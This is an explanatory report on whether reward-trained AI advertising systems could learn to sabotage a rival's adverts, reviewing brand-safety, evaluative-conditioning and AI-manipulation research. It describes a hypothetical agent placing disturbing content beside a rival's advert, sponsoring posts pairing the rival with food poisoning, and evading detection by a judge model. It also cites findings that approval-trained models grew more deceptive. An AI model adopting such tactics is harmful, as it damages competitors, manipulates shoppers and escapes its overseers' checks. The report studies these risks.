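# Can persuasion systems learn to sabotage rival messages through adjacency and association?

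## What indirect sabotage of a rival's message is

Indirect sabotage of a rival's message is the attempt to make a competitor's advert, post or appeal less persuasive without altering it or arguing against it. The saboteur changes what surrounds the message or what it brings to mind. Advertisers already know that surroundings matter, though they mostly think about protecting their own adverts. AI systems now write and place adverts and learn from the clicks or sales that follow, so such a system might learn to sabotage rival messages without anyone suggesting it.

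Suppose two kettle sellers, A and B, advertise to the same shoppers in the same social media feed. B's staff write B's adverts. A uses an AI system that writes A's adverts, decides where and when they run, and can post and comment from A's accounts. The system's only measure of success is A's sales.

The system could do four things. It could improve A's message with clearer wording or a better photograph. It could criticise B openly, saying that B's kettle leaks, at the risk that shoppers think worse of A for the attack. It could change what appears beside B's message, for example by promoting a news story about a kitchen fire so that it appears directly above B's advert. Or it could link B elsewhere with something people dislike, by sponsoring posts that repeatedly place B's name alongside stories of food poisoning, so that a shopper who sees B's advert a week later, in pleasant surroundings,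 likes the kettle a little less. Only the last two are indirect sabotage. In both, B's advert stays as B wrote it and A claims nothing about B.

If the kitchen fire works, it does so through an adjacency effect, which is a change in how people respond to a message because of what appears next to it. The food poisoning relies on an association effect, which is a change in how people evaluate something because of what they have seen it linked with, even when the two no longer appear together. One act can produce both effects. A shopper who sees the fire just before the advert for B's kettle may skip the advert and also like the brand less a month later.

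Sabotage is harder to separate from ordinary competition than the example makes it look. Suppose A's system runs an advert for a cheap kettle directly after B's advert for an expensive one. A's advert makes B's kettle look more expensive, but it is honest. Harm to B is not enough to show sabotage, since a better photograph in A's advert also reduces B's sales. In sabotage, A gains because shoppers respond less well to B's message, and A would gain less if their response to B stayed the same. By that test the cheap kettle is a mixed case, and real cases will often be mixed too.

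### The system, its reward and the surroundings

An optimizer is a system that changes its behaviour to raise a measured score, called its reward. A persuasion system is an optimizer that writes, selects or places messages and whose reward depends on the audience's response. A's system is a persuasion system, and for A, B's advert is the rival message.

Much of this already exists in Advantage+, the automated advertising suite of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes a system in which the advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, a country and some material, and Meta's software chooses the viewers, the version each of them sees, the placement and the price. Meta (2025) says the placement feature looks for the most cost-effective positions across its apps. The software doesn't control what appears next to a competitor's advert in either description.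 A's system can do that only because it can also post, comment and promote other people's content, and this part of the example is hypothetical.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. Meta has used it to train a deployed ad writer, AdLlama, as Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. They started with old adverts for which the advertiser had tried several wordings while keeping the picture, title and target audience the same. They paired these wordings and marked the one in each pair that drew more clicks per view. They then trained a second model, the reward model, on the pairs until it could score new text. The language model wrote adverts, the reward model scored them, and each update made high-scoring text more likely. They penalised the language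 model for drifting too far from the original model and for length, because it tended to write overly long adverts even though nobody had asked for them.

AdLlama could not have learned sabotage from its training, because the training pairs differed only in wording and the reward model had no data on what appeared next to an advert. The training left out the message context, which is everything an audience encounters with or near a message, including posts, comments, other adverts and other search results. A's system is different because it acts on the context and its reward depends on the result.

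*Adjacency Livestream Disclosure Templates* (2023), from the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA), uses the industry term "adjacency" for an advert's position relative to nearby content. The standards behind the templates cover feeds, stories, video and audio. AdExchanger reports on Meta filters that let a brand control whether its adverts appear above or below content it finds unsuitable. These tools are designed for cases where an advert appears near such content through bad luck or a platform's carelessness. They help B avoid whole categories of content, which might reduce the effect of the kitchen fire, but they do nothing about food poisoning stories that run somewhere else.

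### Reading the numbers

Studies of persuasion report their results in several forms that are easy to confuse, most commonly percentage points and relative percentages. If the share of shoppers who click on B's advert falls from 4% to 3%, it has fallen by one percentage point, or by 25% in relative terms. In a medical example from BCcampus, a publisher of open textbooks, statins cut relative risk by 10–15% both in people with coronary artery disease and in people without it, but the absolute reduction over five years is 2 percentage points for those with the disease and 0.4 for those without.

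A single sentence can mix percentage points with relative changes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write competing sales pitches for simulated shoppers and trained the models on the pitches that won. They report a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure is in percentage points. The trained model won about 56.3% of its contests against the untrained one, where an even match would give 50%. The second figure is relative. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose 0.32 points, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches per thousand. The figures also come from two different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7% in relative terms, and the one that raised it by 14.0% gained 5.9 points. Training for audience approval did make these pitches more deceptive,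 but presenting the two figures together makes the increase look larger than it was.

A confidence interval gives the range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. (Strictly, if researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the 95% intervals they computed would contain the true value.) BCcampus' *Fundamental Statistics* recommends looking at both ends of the interval as well as at whether it includes no effect. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 advertisers, AdLlama raised the click rate from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7% over a model that had only learned to imitate good adverts. The standard error that Jiang and colleagues report implies a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 13%, or between about two and forty extra clicks per 10,000 views. The interval excludes zero, so the gain is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain even with this many advertisers.

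Psychologists often measure liking on scales that differ from study to study, so a four-point drop in one study may not mean the same as a four-point drop in another. To compare results, they divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual answers. This gives the effect size d. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023) lists standardised mean differences of this kind for continuous outcomes. If shoppers who saw B's advert in neutral surroundings rate the kettle 60 out of 100 on average, shoppers who saw it under the kitchen fire rate it 56, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 4/20, or 0.2, which by convention counts as small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random shopper from the neutral group would then rate the kettle higher than a random shopper from the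 other group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. With a d of 0.5, the figure would be about 64.

### Whether it works, whether a system would do it, whether anyone could tell

If an experiment showed that the kitchen fire reduces B's sales, we would know how shoppers respond to it. Whether A's system would ever learn to put the fire there, and whether anyone watching the system would notice, are separate questions that each need their own evidence.

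A system's use of a tactic has to be measured separately from the tactic's effect, because one can't be reliably inferred from the other. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people, most of whom talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro while the rest read static information cards. In some conversations the model was told to use manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or guilt. In others it was given only a hidden goal to argue for and an instruction not to deceive. On questions of public policy, the model used such cues in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when not. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two, though they could have missed a small one.

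Akbulut and colleagues could count cues by having a second language model read each reply and flag them, because the cues were in the text. The same method would probably fail on A's system, because a judge that read A's adverts would find only adverts for kettles. The fire story may be true, and B's advert is B's own work. The harm comes from how the three texts are arranged, which none of them shows. This is an inference from how the method works, and no one has observed it in a trained system.

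### An accident and a policy

B's advert will sometimes appear under a news story about a kitchen fire without A's involvement, because feeds are long and the news is often bad. The adjacency effect on shoppers is the same either way, so we can't tell from B's lost sales whether a person or a system arranged the placement. A learned policy, unlike an accident, is a regular way of acting that produces the effect because the effect is rewarded.

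*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) supplies most of the concepts needed to tell these apart. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would raise its reward in training. More exactly, it has an incentive to control X if its actions can affect its reward through X. For A's system, X is the shoppers' response to B's advert. The fire lowers that response, some shoppers who would have bought B's kettle buy A's, and the reward goes up. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system may never act on an incentive, because it has too little data or training, or because it has settled on another strategy that works well enough.

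How a system gets from the opening to the habit is partly a matter of arithmetic. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that when RL updates a model, the change in how common a trait is follows an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. For a trait that one can read off the output itself, it reduces to

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

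Here *T* is the average level of the trait, *s* is a single output's score for that trait, and *ω* is the factor by which the update multiplies the output's probability. Suppose 2% of the actions of A's system put something unpleasant beside B's advert. Those actions get slightly more reward than average, and after some training they are one and a half times as likely as before. The covariance is then 0.02 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.01, and the share rises from 2% to 3%. It keeps rising with further updates of the same kind. If the starting share is zero, the covariance is also zero, however much reward the placement would have earned. Soubki and colleagues saw this in a simulation with 8,192 possible actions, where a trait that no action displayed could not spread.

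This process can occur without A's system hating B, having any notion of sabotage, or being instructed to sabotage. A's managers asked only for sales. Carroll and colleagues reserve the word "intent" for systems that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how their behaviour serves an objective, and a learned policy can fall well short of that. Soubki and colleagues observed something similar in a small language model that they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, five of nine training runs produced a model that followed nearly every wrong suggestion as well. The reward was never for deference itself, but deference had coincided with correct answers often enough to be reinforced.

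That result also complicates the contrast between accident and policy, because A's system can learn a regular habit that harms B even though A gains nothing from the harm. For example, the system might learn to advertise in the evening, when people buy kettles, and its adverts might push B's down the feed into a run of crime stories. This would harm B every night, but A would sell just as many kettles if B's advert stayed where it was.

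*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Kenton and colleagues, suggests a way to tell the cases apart. It counts a system as an agent if the system would act differently were its actions to have different consequences. A rock blocking a stream fails this test because it would stay put even if blocking the stream achieved nothing. To test A's system, one could cut the link between B's loss and A's gain, for instance by retraining the system in a simulated market where shoppers who turn away from B buy nothing. If the system ran the evening adverts only to reach evening shoppers, they should continue, and B's advert should still end up among the crime stories. If it had been putting kitchen fires above B's advert because that brought A customers, the fires should become rarer.

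## How unwelcome neighbouring content changes the response to a message

"Brand safety" is advertisers' term for keeping their adverts away from content that might harm their brand. Most research on adjacency effects comes from people who study brand safety or sell services for it. The usual explanation of the harm is that a shopper who sees B's advert next to something offensive assumes that B chose the spot, or at least tolerates it. On this account, the shopper then trusts B less, likes the kettle less and is less likely to buy it.

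Any of these steps could fail. The shopper might not connect the advert with the post above it, might know that software places most adverts, or might distrust B and still buy the kettle because it is cheap. Researchers have tested these intermediate steps much less often than they have tested whether unwelcome neighbouring content lowers liking or the stated intention to buy. All of their evidence concerns human audiences, and none of the studies involved an AI system arranging a placement to hurt a competitor.

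### Screenshots and tweets

*Brands in Unsafe Places* tests the chain most fully, combining six experiments with data from Twitter (now X). The researchers preregistered the experiments, filing their plans before collecting data. Participants looked at a screenshot of a social media feed or video page containing an advert, then rated the brand from 1 to 7 on statements such as "I would consider buying products from the brand". The table shows how far the average rating fell below the comparison group's. The d values are calculated from the reported means and standard deviations.

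| Advert and its neighbour | Comparison | People in experiment | Drop (points) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional clothing brand below a Facebook post on vaping and health | Advert with no post | 296 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| AT&T below a post on antisemitic behaviour | Post about Hanukkah | 299 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Nissan in a video by David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader | Advert alone | 351 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
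| The same Nissan placement, described in words | Advert alone | 351 (same experiment) | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Clothing brand over a video on vaping at children's concerts | Video about a coffee shop | 397 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Nissan in the Duke video, new participants | Advert with no context | 327 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Nissan in a sombre video on medical racism and maternal deaths | Advert with no context | 327 (same experiment) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
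| Fictional family restaurant over a video on cannabis | White-noise video | 537 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Fictional late-night snack restaurant over the cannabis video | White-noise video | 537 (same experiment) | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Most of the bad placements did moderate damage, and two did essentially none. The sombre video made people feel worse, but they rated Nissan about as highly as people who saw the advert without any context. The restaurant that promised to satisfy "Midnight Munchies" lost nothing beside a video about cannabis, presumably because the two fit together. (The contrast between the restaurants is shakier than the table makes it look. The difference in how much their ratings fell was not statistically significant, although the corresponding difference in trust was.)

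The researchers reason that an advert beside a scientific post about the dangers of smoking should suffer little, yet a post about vaping's effects on health lowered the clothing brand's rating. Part of that drop may come from having any post above the advert, since the comparison group saw no post.

The conditions in these experiments also strongly favoured an adjacency effect. Participants looked at one screenshot, rated the brand straight afterwards and spent no money. A shopper scrolling through a feed would pay less attention and might not think about B again for days.

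For the Twitter data, the researchers worked with a marketing trade association to identify 86 brands whose adverts had appeared beside unsafe content and drawn press coverage. They collected 6.7 million tweets that named these brands in the week before and the week after each incident, and used software to score each tweet from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The average score fell by 0.003 when they compared one day on each side of the incident and by 0.011 when they compared six. Tweets also expressed slightly less trust after the incident in comparisons of up to six days on each side, but not in the seven-day comparison.

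Those changes are tiny, though most of the tweets probably had nothing to do with the incident. They are also hard to interpret. A tweet reporting that a company's advert ran beside a Nazi video contains words the software scores as negative, whatever its writer thinks of the company. The researchers did not compare these brands with brands that had avoided such incidents, and they call this part of their work descriptive.

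The harm seems to vary with the brand and the type of content. In the three days after an incident, the score fell by about 0.011 for service companies and rose by 0.007 for companies that sell products. Brands people buy for pleasure lost more than practical ones, hate speech did more harm than sexual content, and brands people knew and liked lost very little. The sample had only 86 brands, so a few big ones could account for any of these differences.

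### Trust and blame

To find out why ratings fell, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate measurement. Their main proposed explanation was trust, measured by responses to a single statement, "I believe the brand is trustworthy". In the experiment with the video about children's concerts, they compared trust with seven alternatives, including mood, involvement with the advert and commitment to the brand. About three-fifths of the drop in ratings passed through trust.

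That support is limited because the study didn't randomly assign people to trust the brand more or less. Someone who has just come to dislike a company will probably rate it lower on both trust and liking, and the analysis can't show which changed first. An additional experiment with 431 people compared two real brands, one that industry reports rank as highly trusted and one that they rank low. An unsafe video cut the less trusted brand's rating by 1.43 points and the trusted brand's by 0.87. Existing trust seems to protect a brand, though the two companies could differ in many other ways.

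The researchers think judgement matters more than emotion here. Their best evidence is that people who only read about Nissan's advert in the Duke video lowered their ratings of Nissan as much as people who saw the screenshot. But this doesn't rule out emotion, because reading about a Klan leader can also be disgusting. When the researchers later tested trust and negative feeling together, both helped to explain the harm from the Duke video, contributing an estimated 0.45 and 0.36 points respectively.

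These experiments give much less support to blame as an explanation. After participants watched either the video about children's concerts or the one about a coffee shop, the researchers asked them how responsible the brand, the website and the algorithm were for the placement. The answers did not differ detectably between the two videos, even though the unwelcome one lowered trust in the clothing brand.

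By contrast, *Spillover Effects of Brand Safety Violations in Social Media* (Lee, Kim and Lim, 2021) reports two experiments in which placing an advert beside offensive content increased blame and negative emotions, which made people more willing to speak badly of the brand. Participants could believe that the brand had approved the placement or overlooked it, even when the pairing seemed accidental. The harm appeared only when people found the advert intrusive.

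Perhaps the two results conflict less than they appear to. If people assume that companies choose where all their adverts go, they will hold the clothing brand just as responsible beside the coffee shop as beside the vaping video. The responsibility score then stays the same and can't explain the drop, which would come from a change in what the brand seems responsible for. But people who hold brands responsible should then react more strongly than people who blame the algorithm, and *Brands in Unsafe Places* reports no consistent pattern like that. People can also believe both that software placed the advert and that the company was careless to let it, which is closer to what Lee and colleagues describe. No experiment has yet separated "the brand chose this" from "the brand let this happen" well enough to settle the matter.

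### Extremist videos that did no harm

Terrorist propaganda should damage the brands advertised beside it if offensive content reliably has that effect. In *Brand safety*, Bellman, Abdelmoety and colleagues (2018) showed 200 people in two American laboratories eight short videos, each preceded by an unskippable seven-second advert. Two videos were neutral, two violent, two sexual and two about the terrorist group ISIS. Every participant saw all four kinds, so the researchers could compare each person's responses across them.

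The type of video had no significant effect on any of six measures: three kinds of memory for the brand, liking for the advert, attitude to the brand and intention to buy. Attitudes to brands advertised before the ISIS videos averaged 4.53 on a six-point scale, against 4.44 for brands advertised before neutral videos. The published standard errors make a true drop of more than about 0.15 points unlikely. The experiment could detect differences, since some adverts did better than others on all six measures.

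But the advert played before the offensive material, so viewers had already formed their impression of the brand. They answered questions about the brands only after all eight videos, and by then they could name the brand only about half the time, even with the product category as a hint. Someone who can't remember which company advertised before the ISIS video can hardly think worse of that company for it. Bellman and colleagues also note that their participants paid closer attention than people do at home, and that they did not compare these adverts with ones shown in the middle of a video.

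A programme can make the adverts in its breaks less effective by taking up attention they need, even when viewers' trust is unaffected. Earlier television experiments by the psychologist Brad Bushman found that violence and sex in a programme made viewers worse at remembering the adverts, and in one experiment viewers chose fewer discount coupons for the advertised brands. A rival could exploit this by placing any gripping content, offensive or not, next to B, and the audience would have no bad opinion of B to report afterwards.

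### Fake news, hard news and the industry's own studies

Fake news seems to harm a brand advertised beside it even when the story isn't offensive. Marco Visentin, Gabriele Pizzi and Marco Pichierri showed people a web page with a real or a fake story, the logo of a trusted or a distrusted news site, and an advert for a well-known or an obscure car company. According to strategy+business' *How fake news can taint a brand’s image*, the real stories did not change opinions of the car company, but the fake ones made people less inclined to buy from it, visit its showrooms or recommend it. Neither the news site's logo nor the company's fame made a difference. The researchers explain that doubt about the story spread to the advertiser, which is a simpler process than deciding that the company endorsed the story.

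The advertising industry has run larger studies, and their results conflict sharply. In 2018 Cheq, a company that sold technology for keeping adverts away from unsafe content, published one with BMW and Magna, part of the advertising group IPG Mediabrands. They surveyed more than 2,000 people about adverts beside three kinds of content: generally disturbing stories (such as a school shooting), stories that reflected badly on the advertiser (an airline's advert beside a report of that airline dragging off a passenger), and stories that reflected badly on the product (a soft drink advert beside a story about diabetes). Research Live's *Brands hit by ads appearing near negative content* (2018) reports a "2.8x reduction" in people's intent to associate with the brands, and says many participants thought the placement was a deliberate endorsement.

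Converting the 2.8 figure to percentage points requires the starting share. The sponsors also found that two-thirds of people who had been keen to buy a brand became less likely to buy it after seeing its advert beside unsafe content. This finding needs a comparison with equally keen people who saw the advert beside harmless content, because people who start near the top of a scale tend to score lower later, whatever they see. Cheq's business depended on advertisers worrying about where their adverts appeared, and IPG Mediabrands employed a global brand safety officer at one of its agencies.

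Stagwell (2024), another marketing group, found that unwelcome news did almost no harm to the brands advertised beside it. Its polling subsidiary HarrisX surveyed 49,990 American adults. Among the youngest, 65% said they would buy from brands advertised beside a story on the Middle East conflict, compared with 67% for a crime story and 69% for sport. Among mothers, the figure was 70% for a business story and 68% for one with "subway shooting" in its title. A British survey of 22,116 adults in the same year tested six adverts beside eight stories. The differences were less than three percentage points overall, according to The Media Leader's *Advertising adjacent to quality news content is brand-safe regardless of topic*.

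Differences that small rule out the kind of harm seen in the screenshot experiments. Suppose 70% of people would buy from a brand when its advert appears beside a harmless story. If an unwelcome story reduced their inclination to buy by a d of 0.5, only about 51% would. A fall of three percentage points corresponds to a d of less than 0.1.

Stagwell also had a stake in the results. It ran the research as part of a campaign to bring advertisers back to news, it owns the pollster, and the British stories came from its publishing partners. Stagwell says neither the publishers nor the brands had any input. Its studies covered professionally edited news, so they didn't test what happens beside an anonymous post praising Hitler.

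### Where the disagreement comes from

The effect depends largely on the type of content. In the Nissan experiment, the same advert scored 0.69 points lower when it appeared in a white supremacist's video, but showed no measurable drop in a sad but respectable one. This fits both the harm found in the other screenshot experiments and Stagwell's finding that crime and war stories are safe for adverts. The Nissan experiment had roughly 109 people in each group, so it could have missed a small effect of the sad video, but Stagwell's much larger samples make a substantial effect unlikely.

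Content can't explain everything, however. ISIS videos are at least as objectionable as a video about vaping, yet they did not harm the adverts shown with them. This is probably because those adverts played before the videos instead of sharing the screen with them. But the ISIS study also used eight videos and a delayed questionnaire, while the screenshot studies used one image and immediate questions. An experiment that varied only the advert's position would show which difference matters, but none of these studies did that.

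The type of story doesn't explain why the two industry findings differ either. Cheq and Magna counted a school shooting among their unsafe stories, while Stagwell found a gap of only two points for the subway shooting. The studies measured different things, and "intent to associate" with a brand may be easier to shift than a plan to buy from it. The sponsors' interests may also have shaped which figures they emphasized, since each company promoted the result that suited its business. Those interests can't be the whole explanation, because university researchers with nothing to sell have also found both harm and no harm.

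The evidence supports a fairly narrow adjacency effect. Content that people find morally objectionable or untrustworthy can lower their opinion of a brand when it visibly shares a page or video with the brand's advert and they pay attention to both. Unpleasant news from a respectable source probably has little effect. These studies mostly recorded opinions and intentions that people reported soon after seeing the advert, so it remains unclear how long the effect lasts and whether it changes actual purchases.

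### Comments beneath the advert

A competitor seldom controls the slot next to B's advert. Commenting beneath it is much easier, and A's system can do that from any account it runs. The experiments above tested posts, stories and videos as neighbours, so any conclusion about comments is an inference.

In one respect a comment should do more damage than a stray post in a feed, because B can usually hide or delete comments under its own advert, and shoppers may know this. If a racist remark has stayed there for a week, shoppers can reasonably infer that B tolerates it. They couldn't reasonably infer that from a post that an algorithm put above the advert. Comments also share the screen with the message, unlike the ISIS videos, and a reader who opens them is already paying attention.

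On the other hand, a comment has a visible author who is plainly not B, and people are used to seeing rubbish in comment sections. Many hostile comments also criticise the product. "Mine leaked after a month" gives the shopper a reason to avoid the kettle, so any harm it does is not evidence of an adjacency effect. To measure adjacency alone, an experiment would need to use comments that are offensive or obviously dishonest but contain no information about kettles, and vary whether B appears able to remove them.

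### X, Media Matters and a disputed screenshot

The main question in a long-running American lawsuit is whether someone deliberately caused adverts to appear beside offensive posts. In November 2023 Media Matters for America, a non-profit media watchdog, published an article about adverts from well-known companies appearing beside antisemitic, conspiratorial and anti-LGBTQ posts on X. Most of the companies it named then withdrew their advertising, as the appeal judge Graves (2026) recounts in *In re Media Matters for America*. X sued Media Matters in Texas the same month, alleging interference with its contracts, interference with prospective business and business disparagement, roughly the commercial version of defamation.

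In its complaint, X Corp. (2023) accuses Media Matters of producing "manufactured side-by-side images" and presenting them as what ordinary users see. According to X's account, quoted in Wccftech's *The “Thermonuclear Lawsuit” Lobbed By Elon Musk’s X Against Media Matters*, Media Matters followed an unrepresentative set of accounts, then scrolled and refreshed until the pairings it wanted appeared, generating 13 to 15 times as many adverts per hour as an average user sees. Media Matters calls the suit frivolous and says it is meant to "bully X’s critics into silence".

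By that account, X's servers did put the adverts beside the posts, at least for one user. The dispute is over how often this happened to anyone else and whether the article misled readers about it. A genuine screenshot can't settle that, because it would take X's records of what millions of people saw, and some of the relevant posts no longer exist. *Motions To Compel Partially Granted In X Corp. Ad Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a judge ordered X to hand over formerly public posts that it had deleted, but not those that users had deleted voluntarily.

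The courts have not decided whose account is right. A Texas judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2024, a few months after Media Matters had laid off a dozen staff. According to Fortune (2024), the suit is one of several by X's owner, Elon Musk, that have drained the defendants' money. The Texas court also refused Media Matters' request to move the case to California, but in August 2026, nearly three years after X sued, a federal appeals court ordered it to withdraw that refusal and reconsider.

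X also sued the WFA and a group of advertisers over what it called an illegal boycott. A judge dismissed the suit (Engadget, *Judge tosses out X's advertiser boycott lawsuit*). X and the WFA settled in July 2026 (Holt, 2026, *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*). In August, the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to revive its claims against ten advertisers (MediaPost, 2026, *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers*).

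The alleged victim in the Media Matters case is the platform, and Media Matters was not competing with the companies in its screenshots. The case still matters for B because the method X describes doesn't require control of anyone's advertising slot. A rival could reload a feed until B's advert landed beside something vile, then circulate the picture. In the Nissan experiment, people who only read about the placement thought as badly of Nissan as people who saw it, so one rare pairing could reach a large audience this way. No one has shown that a competitor, human or AI, has done this.

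### What B can do about a placement it didn't choose

The kitchen fire story in A's plan now looks unlikely to hurt B much. It is ordinary bad news, and both the sombre Nissan video and Stagwell's surveys suggest that shoppers would disregard it. It might work better if it made people nervous about kettles in particular, but then it could put them off A's kettle too. A hateful post or an obvious hoax would be a more serious threat, especially if B is a small company that few shoppers know or trust.

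B's natural defence is to explain that it didn't choose the placement, but that might leave much of the damage in place. The clothing brand lost trust even though people held it no more responsible beside the vaping video than beside the coffee shop. A quick apology may help more. *Brands in Unsafe Places* reports another experiment, in which 559 people learned of an unsafe placement and how the company had reacted. They rated the company 4.77 if it had responded immediately, 4.33 if it had waited for weeks and 4.04 if it had said nothing. But B would then be apologising for something A had arranged, and shoppers would have no reason to think worse of A.

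## How repeated pairing changes liking

A's sponsored posts linking B with food poisoning would have to work on shoppers who see B's advert later and somewhere else. The posts rely on evaluative conditioning, a change in liking for one thing after it has appeared with something people already like or dislike. A shopper doesn't have to think that B chose to appear in those posts, or expect the kettle to make anyone ill. Walther (2002) contrasts evaluative conditioning, in which people acquire a preference, with the kind of learning in which people come to expect an electric shock when they hear a tone that regularly comes before one.

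As with the adjacency studies, all of this evidence comes from people, and human experimenters chose the pairings.

### From the first picture to the final rating

To test A's plan in a laboratory, an experimenter would start with two kettle brands that participants have no feelings about. Participants watch a slideshow in which one brand, chosen at random, repeatedly appears with unpleasant pictures, such as a filthy kitchen or a sick child. The other brand, the control, appears just as often with dull pictures. The two brands have to be equally familiar because seeing something often can make people like it more. At the end, participants rate both brands without the pictures, and the difference between the ratings is the conditioning effect.

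In *Evaluative Conditioning 2.0*, Sweldens, van Osselaer and Janiszewski (2008) ran a similar experiment with beer, using pleasant pictures where A would use unpleasant ones. They asked 74 students about 43 Belgian beers and kept the eight with the most neutral ratings. Another 57 students then watched a slideshow, supposedly to learn about brands that might enter the American market. Four beers appeared with pictures of people enjoying themselves, such as sailing or cuddling, and the other four with pictures of people doing ordinary things, such as napping on the subway. Each beer appeared eight times. In one version of the slideshow, the beer and its picture were on screen together for three seconds each time.

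The students then rated the beers on a nine-point scale. Among beers that had appeared with the same picture every time, those with cheerful pictures averaged 6.48 and the others 4.88. That is a large gap for a slideshow of a few minutes, especially since the pictures contained no information about how the beers tasted. More pairings produce a larger effect, but Walther, Weil and Langer (2011) cite an experiment in which the effect levelled off after about 20 pairings.

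### How large the effect is

In *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010) combined 214 studies and found an average d of 0.52 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.582). In the earlier example of kettle ratings out of 100, that would be a gap of about ten points. If the ratings of the two groups follow bell curves, the curves would share about 80% of their area, and about 70% of the people who saw the unpleasant pictures would rate the brand below the control group's average, compared with 50% if the pictures had no effect.

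The interval is narrow because there were so many studies, but it describes only the average. Hofmann and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Effects were larger when people knew which things had appeared together, and when the pleasant or unpleasant item stayed on screen long enough for them to see it consciously. Effects were smaller if the brand had later appeared several times on its own. They were also smaller when researchers used implicit measures, inferring liking from behaviour such as reaction times, than when people reported how much they liked something.

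The average effect size (d) probably overstates the harm A could do, even to an unknown brand. Many experiments compare something shown with pleasant items to something shown with unpleasant ones, so d includes both a gain for the first and a loss for the second. If the gain and loss were equal, the loss would be about half of d.

B isn't an unknown brand, so studies that tried to change existing attitudes are a better guide. *Evaluative conditioning in humans* mixes many kinds of target, but *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025) focuses on attempts to change established attitudes and behaviour. It combines 505 effects from 23,845 people and finds an average g of 0.21 (g is d with a correction for small samples). That would be about four points on the kettle scale, and the two bell curves would share about 92% of their area. Effects were smaller when measured after a delay. There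 were also signs of publication bias (studies with disappointing results going unpublished), but the studies differed too much for a firm conclusion.

These interventions had larger effects on implicit measures than on what people reported, the reverse of the pattern in Hofmann and colleagues' data. This may be because people with a settled opinion of, say, beer can repeat it whatever pictures they have just seen, while people rating an unfamiliar logo have little except the pictures to go on.

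### A link or a belief

Psychologists disagree about why pairing changes liking. One account is that the process is automatic. If a shopper sees B's name beside stories about food poisoning often enough, a mental link forms between the two, whether or not the shopper draws any conclusion. In *Evaluative Conditioning*, Jones, Olson and Fazio (2010) propose a version they call implicit misattribution, in which the shopper feels slightly disgusted while looking at the story and B's name together, and mistakes the disgust for a reaction to B.

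The psychologist Jan De Houwer and others argue instead that people form a belief about how the two things are related. The shopper might think "B keeps coming up in stories about food poisoning" and treat that as a reason to be wary of B. In *Evaluative Conditioning From the Perspective of the Associative-Propositional Evaluation Model*, Gawronski and Bodenhausen (2018) defend a mixed account, in which links mainly shape people's immediate reactions and reasoning shapes the opinions they state.

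The accounts lead to much the same predictions as long as shoppers don't know about A's role. Suppose a newspaper then reveals that A paid for the posts. If the dislike rested on a belief, it should largely disappear, because the pairing is now evidence about A, not B. An automatic link should survive the news, so a shopper might sincerely say "I've got nothing against B" and still feel slightly reluctant when picking up the box.

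Stated opinions alone can't show whether pairing changes liking through automatic links or through beliefs. Supporters of automatic links accept that people can correct what they say once they suspect an influence, and a shopper who formed a belief might still think "there must have been something in it." The two accounts differ more clearly over implicit measures.

Sweldens's doctoral thesis, *Evaluative Conditioning 2.0* (2009), describes an experiment fairly close to this situation. After 214 students watched a slideshow of beers paired with pleasant or neutral pictures, half of them read a warning that the pictures contained no valuable information about taste or quality and that they might do better not to rely on them. All the students then rated the beers and did a timed task in which a beer appeared for half a second before a word they had to sort as positive or negative. Someone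 who likes the beer should sort the positive words faster.

The warning reduced the effect on stated opinions but didn't remove it. Among students who had seen each beer followed by the same picture every time, the gap between the two kinds of beer was 0.92 points without the warning and 0.38 with it. Among students who had seen each beer on screen with a series of different pictures, the gap was 0.81 without the warning and 0.55 with it, a drop that could be due to chance. In the timed task, the warning had no detectable effect in either group.

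The timed task is only weak evidence for automatic links. Its effects were tiny even without a warning, so the experiment could easily have missed a partial reduction caused by the warning. Sweldens also argues that varied pictures make the new attitude harder to correct. The main analysis doesn't establish that, because the warning's effects did not differ significantly between the two groups. A further analysis, which left out the fastest responders and adjusted for other factors, did find a difference.

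The warning to students described the pictures as uninformative but, unlike the newspaper story, didn't mention a competitor who had arranged them to do harm. Shoppers who learned about A might feel sorry for B or angry with A, and either feeling could change their opinion of B's kettle. The experiment can't show how much of the dislike would remain after that.

### Whether people have to notice the pairing

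The best-known evidence that pairing can change liking without people noticing comes from the surveillance task, which Michael Olson and Russell Fazio introduced in 2001. *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task* (Moran, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered replication with 1,478 adults in 12 laboratories, using a procedure that Olson and Fazio had approved.

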